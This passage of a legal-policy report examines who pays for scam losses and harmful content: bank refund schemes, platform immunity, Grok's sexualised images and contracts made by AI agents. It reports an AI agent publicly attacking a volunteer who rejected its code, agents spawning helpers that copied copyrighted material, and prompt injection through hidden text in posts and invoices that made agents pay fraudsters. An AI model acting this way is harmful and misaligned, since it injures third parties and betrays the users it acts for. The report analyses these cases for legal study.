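- Since June 2025 it has also had to react when an account with at least S$50,000 loses more than half its balance within a day, by blocking or delaying further payments.
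- Telecoms companies must block text messages that use unregistered sender names, and filter out messages that contain known malicious links.

A list like this makes claims quicker to settle, because nobody has to decide what a reasonable bank would have done or weigh one firm's fault against another's. But once a firm has done everything on the list, the framework gives it no further reason to prevent losses. The telecoms company has even less incentive, since it pays only when the bank has done everything required of it. Banks will meet their requirements more often as they improve, so the telecoms company's exposure should grow.

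The "bank" in this scheme is the victim's own bank or e-wallet provider. The bank that holds the mule account is outside the waterfall and pays nothing. OCBC's search for mule accounts may help victims and the police, but the framework does not reward the bank for it. Social networks and messaging apps are also outside the waterfall, but a separate law on online crime lets the government impose anti-scam measures on them.

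### Australia: shares according to fault

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more of the chain than any of the others. Parliament passed the law in February 2025 and it took effect that month, but it binds a firm only once the responsible minister designates the firm's industry. The government plans to designate banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms first, including social networks, messaging services and search engines that sell advertising. In late 2025 it proposed that the designations begin on 1 July 2026, with detailed codes for each industry to follow. This timetable was only a proposal, so a firm or victim would need to check whether the relevant designation and code have taken effect before relying on them.

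In Australia, firms in a designated industry must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, share information about them and deal with complaints. The maximum penalty for a serious breach is more than A$50 million, and it can be higher for a large company. The penalty could therefore be a much stronger incentive than having to refund individual customers. But regulators must first discover and prove the breach, whereas a British receiving bank is charged for every valid claim.

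Victims have no automatic right to a refund. They can complain to the firms and then to an ombudsman, or sue for a loss that a breach caused. When several firms are responsible, each pays according to its share of the fault. If a victim lost A$10,000, for instance, a court might hold the platform 50% responsible, the receiving bank 30% and the sending bank 20%. The receiving bank would owe A$3,000, but the law does not fix its percentage in advance.

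Dividing the loss this way seems fairer than making the receiving bank pay half of everything, and it gives every firm in the chain a reason to take care. But somebody has to work out the percentages. In an Australian court, the victim may have to show what went wrong inside several companies whose records she has never seen. An ombudsman should make this cheaper, and the law allows for guidelines on how firms should divide the compensation when they settle complaints. How well those guidelines work will probably matter more to most victims than the right to sue.

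The law also gives firms some protection when they act on a reasonable suspicion that proves wrong. They are not liable for blocking or disrupting an activity for up to 28 days while they investigate, provided they act in good faith and proportionately. This removes part of the conflict between helping a stranger and obeying a customer, which worried Mrs Justice Eady in the Santander case. However, an honest trader might consider the protection too generous if a bank froze their account for three weeks.

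### The five schemes compared

| Scheme | Trigger | Who pays | Cap | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement rules | A scam deceives the victim into ordering a payment | Sending and receiving banks, half each | £85,000 per claim | In force since October 2024 |
| Nacha's monitoring rule (US) | The bank receives ACH payments | No new payer; losses stay where they were | None, as there is no refund | In force since March 2026 for large receivers and June 2026 for the rest |
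| EU: fake bank | A fraudster poses as the consumer's own bank | Her bank, which may recover from another payment firm or a platform at fault | None | Awaiting Parliament's final vote |
| EU: missing monitoring | A bank fails to monitor a fraudulent payment | The victim's bank, which recovers from the receiving bank if that bank was at fault | None | Awaiting Parliament's final vote |
| Singapore's framework | Phishing leads to an unauthorised payment and a firm has broken a listed duty | The victim's bank, or the telecoms company if the bank complied | None | In force since December 2024 |
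| Australia's framework | A firm's breach of duty causes a scam loss | The firms at fault, in proportion | None in the law itself | Law in force since February 2025; binds designated industries only |

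## When are platforms and networks liable for what others send through them?

Most of the payment rules do not require the social network that showed a victim a fake advertisement to pay anything. To get compensation from the network, she has to rely on the general law on intermediaries, which grew out of disputes over defamation, terrorism, music piracy and stolen photographs. Legal systems differ mainly on what has to happen before the firm is liable. American courts often require proof that it meant to help the wrongdoer, while EU law usually requires only that it knew about the content and left it up. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice and Brazil's Supreme Court went further and allowed liability before anyone had complained.

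### Section 230 and other people's content

Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 in response to the Prodigy ruling on screened messages. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 230 prevents courts from holding an online service liable as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another person provided.

Suppose an American loses $20,000 after watching a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, and she sues the social network for carelessly showing it. Section 230 will normally defeat her claim, because the suit treats the network as the publisher of a fraudster's video.

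A network is normally immune even if it knew about the video. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and complained to America Online repeatedly. The Fourth Circuit still held the company immune. It feared that if a complaint were enough to make services liable, they would delete whatever anyone complained about.

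Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith. A platform can therefore read complaints and search for scams without increasing its liability, whereas an American bank's liability can increase if its staff read its name-mismatch warnings. But the platform is just as protected if it doesn't search, so any incentive to search must come from elsewhere, such as advertisers who don't want their ads next to scams.

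The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, so copyright owners can still sue internet companies. It also does not cover content that the service helped to make. The statute, reprinted in the Wyoming Legislature's *47 USCS § 230*, defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing website required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them by their answers. An appeals court held that the site had helped to develop those answers and so was not immune for them, though it was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box.

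Claimants can also challenge a service's design instead of its content. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that claims about design and safety features have sometimes gone ahead where claims about publishing would have met a strong section 230 defence. One of its examples, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), concerned a Snapchat filter showing the user's speed. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving, and the court let them sue because their complaint concerned Snap's own product. The defrauded investor could similarly argue that the network built an advertising system that let anonymous criminals buy space. But a court might still attribute her loss to the fraudster's video.

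### When knowledge is not enough

Section 230 is only a defence, so even where it doesn't apply, a claimant needs a rule that makes the platform's conduct wrongful. Two Supreme Court rulings have made such rules harder to use.

In the first, the family of Nawras Alassaf sued Twitter, Facebook and Google after a member of ISIS killed him in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub. They relied on a statute that lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets it by knowingly providing substantial assistance. ISIS had used the companies' platforms, and the family said the companies did little to prevent it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Offering ISIS the same service as everyone else and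 failing to remove it did not meet that definition.

On the same day, the Court disposed of *Gonzalez v. Google*, a similar case it had taken to interpret section 230. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* points out that the Court relied on *Taamneh* and so did not decide the section 230 question.

Cox Communications, an internet access provider, had much more specific information than Twitter did. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices identifying accounts allegedly sharing music illegally. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* describes Cox's 13-strike policy, which started with polite requests and ended with disconnection. In those two years, Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered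 it to pay $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

The Supreme Court threw out the verdict on 25 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove that intention in two ways:

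- The provider induced the infringement. In 2005 the Court held the file-sharing company Grokster liable on this basis, because it had marketed its software to former users of Napster, a service known for pirated music.
- The provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony's video recorder passed this test in 1984, since people could use it to record a programme and watch it later.

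Cox had done neither, so receiving more notices would not have made it liable under this test. It had sent warnings that discouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wanted a narrower ruling. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a further basis for liability, but would have held that the record companies had not proved it. In her view, a court can sometimes infer that a firm intended a harm if it knew the harm was substantially certain and went ahead anyway. But each notice Cox received identified only a connection. After three notices about a family home, Cox might expect more infringement there, but it would not know which family member was responsible, or whether a neighbour was using the Wi-Fi. It knew even less about connections that served hospitals, university housing or the customers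 of smaller internet providers.

The two approaches would give different results for a firm that knows which customer is breaking the law and keeps serving that customer. Sotomayor's would allow a court to infer intent, while the majority's would require some further step to encourage the infringement. Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's. He argues that an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers that it can end, whereas Sony had no further dealings with the people who bought its recorders. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, welcome the majority's ruling as a corrective for copyright law. One practical argument for their view is that disconnecting a household because one member shared songs severely penalizes the others. Ochoa also thinks disconnection would be disproportionate, but he would have used Sotomayor's reasoning to avoid it.

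The ruling also weakened a bargain from 1998, when Congress gave internet companies safe harbours from copyright claims on certain conditions. They must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, and hosts must also remove infringing material when a copyright owner notifies them. Sotomayor objected that a provider with no realistic risk of liability does not need a safe harbour, and so has no reason to meet its conditions. The majority answered that the safe harbours are defences and do not create liability. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Decorative Safe Harbors* makes a criticism similar to Sotomayor's of Cox, Taamneh and Gonzalez together.

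Ochoa still expects hosts to keep removing material on request. A host stores the infringing copy on its own servers, so a court might hold it directly liable, and direct liability requires neither knowledge nor intent. Cox therefore helps companies that only carry traffic more than those that store files. Ochoa thinks Cox also reinforces an earlier decision that credit-card companies are not liable for processing payments to websites accused of infringement.

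Cox is a copyright ruling, and the majority relied partly on the wording of the Copyright Act, which does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. The ruling does not decide claims for negligence, fraud or trademark infringement. For trademarks, the Supreme Court's 1982 test is much closer to the one it rejected in Cox. A supplier is liable if it continues to serve someone whom it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. If an American company hosted the copycat Russell & Bromley shops and ignored the brand's complaints, it could be liable under this test. Ochoa predicts that defendants in such cases will try to use Cox to narrow the test.

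### A complaint changes the position in Europe

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can put a host's safe harbour at risk by sending it a notice that gives the exact location of some content and explains why it is illegal. The notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent firm could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A link to the fake investment video, with a statement from the celebrity that he never made it, would probably be enough, but a complaint that the network is "full of scams" would not.

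A host that ignores the notice loses a defence but does not automatically become liable. The investor must still find a claim in her own country's law, such as negligence. If Parliament approves it, the EU Payment Services Regulation will give banks a more direct way to recover certain refunds from platforms.

The act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. A host does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily searches what users post. Companies that only transmit data, such as internet access providers, have a stronger safe harbour, which a notice alone does not remove.

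The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the act. The first such fine, in late 2025, was €120 million against the social network X. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the Commission objected, among other things, to the platform's blue checkmarks, which it thought could expose users to scams. The fine does not compensate any users defrauded by accounts with checkmarks. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case.

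### The 48-hour rule in the United States

Congress has introduced a notice rule of its own for intimate images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without the consent of the person shown, and it covers images made with AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes it as the main federal law specifically about AI so far. Platforms that host users' content must follow a set procedure:

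1. The person shown, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication and gives contact details.
2. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request.
3. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies that it knows about.

The act is quick because it omits protections for the person who posted the image, such as a formal chance to reply. It also shields platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, so platforms have good reason to grant doubtful requests. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the act, and victims cannot sue under it if a platform misses the deadline.

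Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the procedure, so there has been little time to see how strictly the commission will enforce it. The criminal part took effect a year earlier. In the spring of 2026, an Ohio man pleaded guilty to offences that included publishing AI-generated images of this kind.

### Checks before anyone complains

Removing a post quickly may not help much. On 1 August 2018 someone placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace, claiming that a woman was offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

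A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the award because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host, and a higher court then asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. The reply came from the Grand Chamber, the large panel that hears the Court's most important cases (Woods, 2025, *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*).

The judges approached the case through data protection law. They held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in its users' advertisements, and so responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for how the site used those data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) sets out what a marketplace must do as a result:

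- Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life.
- It must check whether the advertiser is the person whose data appear there.
- If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has given explicit consent or another exception applies.
- It must take measures to prevent other websites from copying such advertisements unlawfully.

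The Court added that a marketplace cannot avoid these duties by relying on the hosting safe harbour. It was interpreting an older directive, but the judgment still affects hosts today because the Digital Services Act now contains the same exemptions and the ban on general monitoring, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes.

The law could plausibly have been read differently. In February 2025 the Court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, had advised that a marketplace need not systematically check advertisements before publishing them. Euronews (2025) reported that he considered the marketplace a controller only of its registered advertisers' data, and thought it had to verify those advertisers' identity.

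It is uncertain how far the ruling extends beyond marketplaces. Taylor Wessing thinks a platform could be a controller of personal data in users' posts if it has enough control over those data. The law firm Reed Smith describes a potential shift from removing content after a complaint to preventing harm before publication. But the specific checks apply to sensitive data, so they would do little about the fake investment video. A celebrity's face is personal data, but a false claim that he recommends an investment is not about his health, politics or sex life.

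The Court's reasoning fits a fake nude much better. The Court treated the contents of the advertisement as sensitive data even though the Romanian woman said they were untrue, so a host probably cannot excuse itself by saying that an AI model invented the picture.

The checks also burden honest users. If someone advertising for a flatmate mentions her own disability, the advertisement contains information about her health, so the site would have to confirm that she is the person described before accepting it. That is expensive for a small website and makes anonymous posting difficult.

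Brazil's Supreme Court chose different circumstances for early liability. Until 2025, Brazilian law generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the court held that rule partly unconstitutional. For most illegal content, a private notice is now enough to put the platform at risk, although defamation claims still generally require a court order. For two kinds of distribution the court went further and presumed the platform liable without any notice:

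- paid advertisements and posts that someone has paid the platform to promote
- artificial distribution networks, which spread content through chatbots or other bots

The platform can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and removed the content within a reasonable time. The court said expressly that this is not strict liability. The presumption mainly relieves the victim of having to show what happened inside the company.

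If the fake investment video had run as a paid advertisement in Brazil, the network would have to show what it did to stop it. That seems reasonable, because the network would have sold the advertisement to the fraudster and could have asked who was buying it and what was in it before anyone saw it. A host has no comparable opportunity with each free post its users upload.

### When the platform's own model makes the content

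The rules so far are based on the assumption that someone other than the platform made the harmful content. Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI and integrated into X, undermined that assumption. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress the people shown.

A study cited in a Minnesota court order examined the first 11 days after a social media site launched a one-click AI image-editing tool. It estimated that about 65% of the pictures were photorealistic sexualised images, some 3 million in total, or 190 a minute. Roughly 23,000 of these showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the same number of child abuse images for Grok. The Take It Down Act allows 48 hours for removing an image, and in that time a tool producing 190 a minute would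 make about 547,000 more.

In the United States, the first question is whether section 230 protects xAI. The user supplied the photograph and the instruction, and Grok generated the new image. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises the scholar Arias's argument that a generative AI platform cannot be a speaker, because all its content ultimately comes from third parties. Arias wants policymakers, not courts, to decide how section 230 applies. The magazine Reason argues instead that a chatbot is itself the content provider.

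The statute's wording favours Reason's conclusion, though the provider would be the company, since software cannot be sued. A firm counts as a provider if it is responsible even "in part" for creating the content, and the model adds the part of a fake nude that harms the victim. Roommates.com lost its immunity for a much smaller contribution, writing a questionnaire. Arias's argument is stronger when a model mostly repeats what others have written. When ChatGPT directed shoppers to copycat shoe shops, fraudsters had made the shops but the model had written the answer that included them, so a court might treat the link separately from the recommendation.

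A victim who gets past section 230 still has to prove that the AI maker is liable. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, she would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Vergnolle mentions evidence that could help her, including internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

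The American cases are at an early stage. A federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive images to train it further. No court has yet found that this happened. xAI has also tried to shift the blame to users, and in July it sued one over abusive images, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Even if xAI wins, one user probably could not pay for harm on this scale.

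Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users create sexualised images of people without their consent (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). Fines can reach $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech, and the US Justice Department supported the company. Some civil liberties groups also thought parts of the law went too far.

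Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms strongly favoured the state, but he has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes his observation that the state had concluded it was "not enough" to act against users once harmful images were circulating.

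In the EU, the Commission's investigation of Grok on X was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle argues that X should already have treated Grok as a risk under the Digital Services Act. She found that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system. Yet X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

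The duty to assess risks has little value if a platform can leave its own chatbot out of the assessment. A Commission ruling on this point would matter to any large platform that adds an AI model to its service. The EU also began to apply a ban on AI "nudification" tools that same week, but Vergnolle asks whether new rules are better than enforcing the old ones.

X's legal position depends on how an image reaches the public. If Grok posts the picture as a reply on X, X is hard to describe as a neutral host of someone else's content. If a user makes the picture in a separate Grok app and uploads it to an unrelated forum, the forum is an ordinary host and would have the usual defences until someone complains, subject in Europe to whatever checks Russmedia requires.

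### When an outside agent writes the post

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a free software project. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. The company that hosted the blog had not built the agent or asked for the post, so its legal position looks much closer to America Online's in the Zeran case than to xAI's.

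Section 230 still fits posts by AI agents awkwardly, because it protects a host from liability for what another "person or entity" provided, and an AI agent is legally neither. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the law treats AI as property, which has no duties and cannot be a defendant. A court would therefore have to find a person or company responsible for the post. The obvious candidate is the deployer, who set up the agent and let it publish, but the developer might also be partly responsible. The statute's phrase "in whole or in part" is broad enough to cover either, so the host would probably keep its immunity.

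The victim may then have nobody to sue successfully. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. Without further instructions, the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not know about the copying and could not supervise it, and the developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses. The Cox ruling, issued three weeks after they wrote this, makes the copyright claim harder still, because the claimant must now prove that the developer induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Similarly, a deployer who told an agent only to promote her software did not consciously take part in the agent's attack on a volunteer.

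Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how the agent worked in order to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved. Courts would treat the goals it pursued as evidence about intent, its ability to predict consequences as evidence about foresight, and its safety features as evidence about care. This could help a victim's case against a deployer who removed an agent's safeguards, but only if the victim can find out who the deployer is. The host may be the only firm with a record of that.

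On Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, AI agents write the posts and people are supposed only to read them. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site could not tell whether an "agent" was really a person using a script. With an average of nearly ninety agents per person, a host achieves very little by removing one agent's account.

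Moltbook's protection could depend on how much it directs the agents that use it. An agent joins by reading the site's instructions, which originally told it to return every few hours for more. Instructions about how to post are unlikely to threaten that protection, but if a site told agents what to post, an American court could find that it had helped to develop the content, as one did with Roommates.com. Similarly, under the Digital Services Act, a host loses its safe harbour when the user acts under the host's authority or control. That limit could be important for agents, because they may follow a website's instructions much more literally than people do.

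A post can also contain hidden instructions that make other people's AI agents send money. Such a post resembles a computer virus more than an opinion, but American hosts may still be immune from liability for it. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), an appeals court held that section 230 protected the company after one user allegedly sent another a program that disrupted his computer.

The main argument for section 230 is that hosts who fear liability will silence lawful speakers. This argument applies less strongly to posts that no person wrote. A host can also limit how often AI agents post, or require a deployer's name, without silencing a person. But many people use AI to help them say what they mean, including people who write with difficulty or in a second language, and hosts often cannot tell their posts from those an agent wrote alone. If the law gave less protection to machine-written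 posts, a cautious host might remove anything that seemed machine-written.

Brazil's approach avoids part of that difficulty because it depends on how content spreads, not on who wrote it. A platform can measure payments, posting rates and coordinated accounts more reliably than it can identify an author. But the term "artificial distribution network" does not distinguish a fraudster's bots from a forum of honest AI agents, so read literally, it could cover everything on Moltbook.

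## What must a business do when it deals with an AI agent?

Unlike a company that hosts posts, a shop, bank or website has to accept an order, send a payment or open an account before an AI agent can do much harm, so it has a chance to check first. How much checking the law requires is unclear, because most of the rules were written before software could pick a supplier and pay the bill. Agents still bring in little business, but the amount is growing. John Lewis, a British department store, has said that searches from AI agents rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to RUSI.

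### Who authorised the payment?

In Abbasova's example, hidden text in an invoice led a small business's AI agent to pay a fraudster. Suppose the invoice was for £800. UK law gives the owner two possible ways to claim a refund, and both could fail.

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. A customer authorises a payment by consenting to it, and she can consent in advance without approving each invoice. If she tells an AI agent to settle her invoices, and a stranger uses instructions hidden in an email to make it pay him, her bank can argue that the agent settled an invoice as she had told it to. She can reply that she agreed to pay her supplier, not the stranger.

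The customer's argument that she didn't authorise the payment is stronger if she had limited the agent to paying existing suppliers, using bank details that a person had verified, because paying a new account would then go beyond anything she had agreed to. If she had let the agent decide whom to pay, the bank has the better argument. RUSI notes that the rules don't make clear which of these permissions a customer gives when she sets up an agent. The bank may have seen only a correct login, but under the regulations a login record doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised the payment.

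The other route is the refund scheme for authorised push payment (APP) scams. It applies when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades a "consumer", a term that includes microenterprises. Here the fraudster deceived software, and the owner never read the invoice. Abbasova concludes that an agent's payment may fall outside both routes, because it may count as authorised, which rules out the first, and may lack the deceived human that the second requires.

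The bank's two defences are hard to reconcile. To defeat the first claim, it has to treat the agent's decision as the owner's, but to defeat the second, it has to argue that deceiving the agent did not deceive the owner. If a human bookkeeper had fallen for the invoice, the bank could hardly argue that the business was not deceived, since a company can only be deceived through whoever acts for it. An ombudsman or court might reason the same way about software. But the two definitions come from separate rules, and a court could read each narrowly.

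The answer also determines what the receiving bank pays. The table applies if the owner was not grossly negligent and her bank deducts the full £100 excess from an APP refund.

| Classification of the £800 payment | Owner receives | Her bank bears | Receiving bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £800 | £800 | Nothing automatically |
| APP scam | £700 | £350 | £350 |
| Neither | £0 | £0 | £0 |

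The receiving bank held the same mule account in all three cases, but it has a financial reason to find that account only if the payment counts as an authorised push payment (APP) scam.

### Refunds in the EU and the United States

EU law also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, and in October 2026 the Court of Justice restated how quickly they must do so. A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She typed in her login details, and the thief took about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

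In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026), known as *Tukowiecka*, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day, even if it believes she was grossly negligent. The bank can then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence, so in practice the bank, not the customer, has to go to court. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer herself of fraud and reports them to the authorities.

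The *Tukowiecka* ruling would help a European business whose agent paid the wrong account, but only if the payment was unauthorised. In that case a thief had logged in with stolen details, so nobody disputed that the payment was unauthorised. A bank facing a claim over a hijacked agent would probably begin by arguing that the payment was authorised. The UK regulations come from the same directive, but the ruling does not bind British courts.

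The American equivalent, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects only consumers, so a business owner would have to rely on other law. If a consumer promptly reports that someone has stolen access to her account, the act limits her loss to $50, according to *Banks’ responsibility for scams* from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

American lawyers disagree about how to treat transfers made by scammers who tricked customers into giving them access. The regulators' official interpretation treats a transfer as unauthorised if whoever made it got the customer's login or card through fraud. The National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* explains that courts have applied this even to customers who handed over access voluntarily. In a Maine case, a fraudster persuaded a credit union member to install remote-access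 software and then moved money between her accounts. Orrick's *District court narrows consumer’s fraud claims against credit union* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the judge dismissed some of her claims and let others continue.

*Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams* (Singleton, 2026) warns policymakers against making a bank cover scam losses when it did nothing wrong. NCLC's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025) urges Congress to extend protection to people whom a fraudster deceives into making the transfer themselves.

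The type of payment also matters, because banks have traditionally treated wire transfers as outside the Electronic Funds Transfer Act. Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies* describes a growing division among judges. New York State sued Citibank over customers who lost money through online wire transfers, including one who allegedly lost $40,000 after a scammer changed her password. A federal appeals court scheduled argument in the case for 6 April 2026, according to Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?*.

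A hijacked agent fits the American rule poorly. A fraudster who plants hidden text never obtains the customer's login, because the agent already has it. The act also excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave access, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. It is unsettled whether software counts as a "person" here. A customer whose agent obeys a hidden instruction could therefore have less protection than one who read her password to a stranger over the phone.

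### When an agent's order binds its user

A shop that accepts an AI agent's order usually has a contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but the program has no legal authority of its own. It is closer to a vending machine, whose owner must honour a sale even if she was unaware of it when it happened. English courts reach much the same result from general contract principles.

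Suppose a café owner tells her agent to reorder 10 boxes of paper cups at £30 a box. The agent mistakes the units and orders 1,000, so the wholesaler's website receives an order for £30,000 instead of £300. The owner's instruction does not help her much by itself, because the wholesaler could not see it.

She has a better argument if the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when he meant the same price per skin, which cut the price by about two-thirds. The judge refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have known about the mistake. American courts can also release someone from a contract she made by serious mistake if the other side had reason to know about the mistake, unless she had taken on the risk.

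If the café was a new customer and the wholesaler often sold 1,000 boxes at a time, the order would probably stand. If the café had bought 10 boxes a month for two years, the wholesaler would have reason to suspect an error, and it would be unwise to ship the order without asking for confirmation. A person's "yes" would normally be enough, but the agent might repeat its mistake, so a careful wholesaler would contact the owner.

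In English law, the mistake must also concern the terms of the deal. This one does, because the owner asked for 10 boxes and the order was for 1,000. If she had instead told the agent to buy "whatever we need" and it had wildly overestimated how much coffee she would sell, the agent would have ordered the quantity it intended. That would be a bad business decision, and the order would still bind her.

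Even then, the wholesaler could not normally demand the full £30,000 for cups it had not delivered. If it resold them at £27 a box, its loss would be about £3,000 plus expenses.

Consumers can get out of a purchase more easily. In the UK and the EU they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Online shops there must also let customers find and correct input errors before ordering. The American act lets an individual undo an error she made while dealing with a shop's software if the software gave her no chance to correct it. But that provision covers errors "made by the individual", and a court might not extend it to errors made by her own software.

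The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, drafted by a United Nations commission, attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. This rule would protect the café owner from the wholesaler who had two years of her orders on file. The Model Law has no legal force until a country adopts it.

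### What does a program know?

It is harder to judge what each side knew when both use software. Suppose a shop's system lists a £1,200 laptop at £12, and a customer's agent buys 20 before anyone notices. A person would have suspected an error, but no one checked the price, so it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

Singapore's highest court faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. The majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. He had set the extreme price as a fallback for times when market data was missing, not as a trap for traders who had made a mistake, so the majority upheld the contracts. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew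 what had happened would have recognised the error.

The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it works much less well for a shopping agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote a rule about £12 laptops. The developer trained the model to shop in general, and the customer may have said only "find me a cheap one". A court that looked for a programmer to blame would find none, and the shop would lose. Lord Mance's approach would still give a sensible answer, because it depends on the price and not on how the software works.

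AI agents may also leave records that older trading programs did not. If the agent's log contains the words "this price is probably an error", the shop would have striking evidence. But it is uncertain whether the customer would count as knowing about the error, just as it is uncertain whether a bank "knows" what is in an alert that no employee has read.

### What an agent's credentials prove

A wholesaler could avoid many of these disputes if it could check who had sent an agent and with what instructions. Card networks and technology companies began to release systems for this in 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses digital signatures, which work as follows:

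1. The agent's provider creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private one and places the public one in a directory that shops can search.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the shop's address, the time and a code that works only once.
3. The shop looks up the public key and checks that it matches the signature.

A match shows that the request came from a registered provider's agent, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it is not a copy of an old request. It does not show that the customer wanted the goods. An agent taken over by hidden text on a web page will sign the fraudster's order just as it would an honest one.

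Other systems limit what the agent can spend. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a token, a substitute card number that the network can tie to a particular agent and set of permissions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Mastercard and American Express supported at its launch, uses signed records called mandates. One records the customer's request and limits, another records the exact items and price, and a third shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

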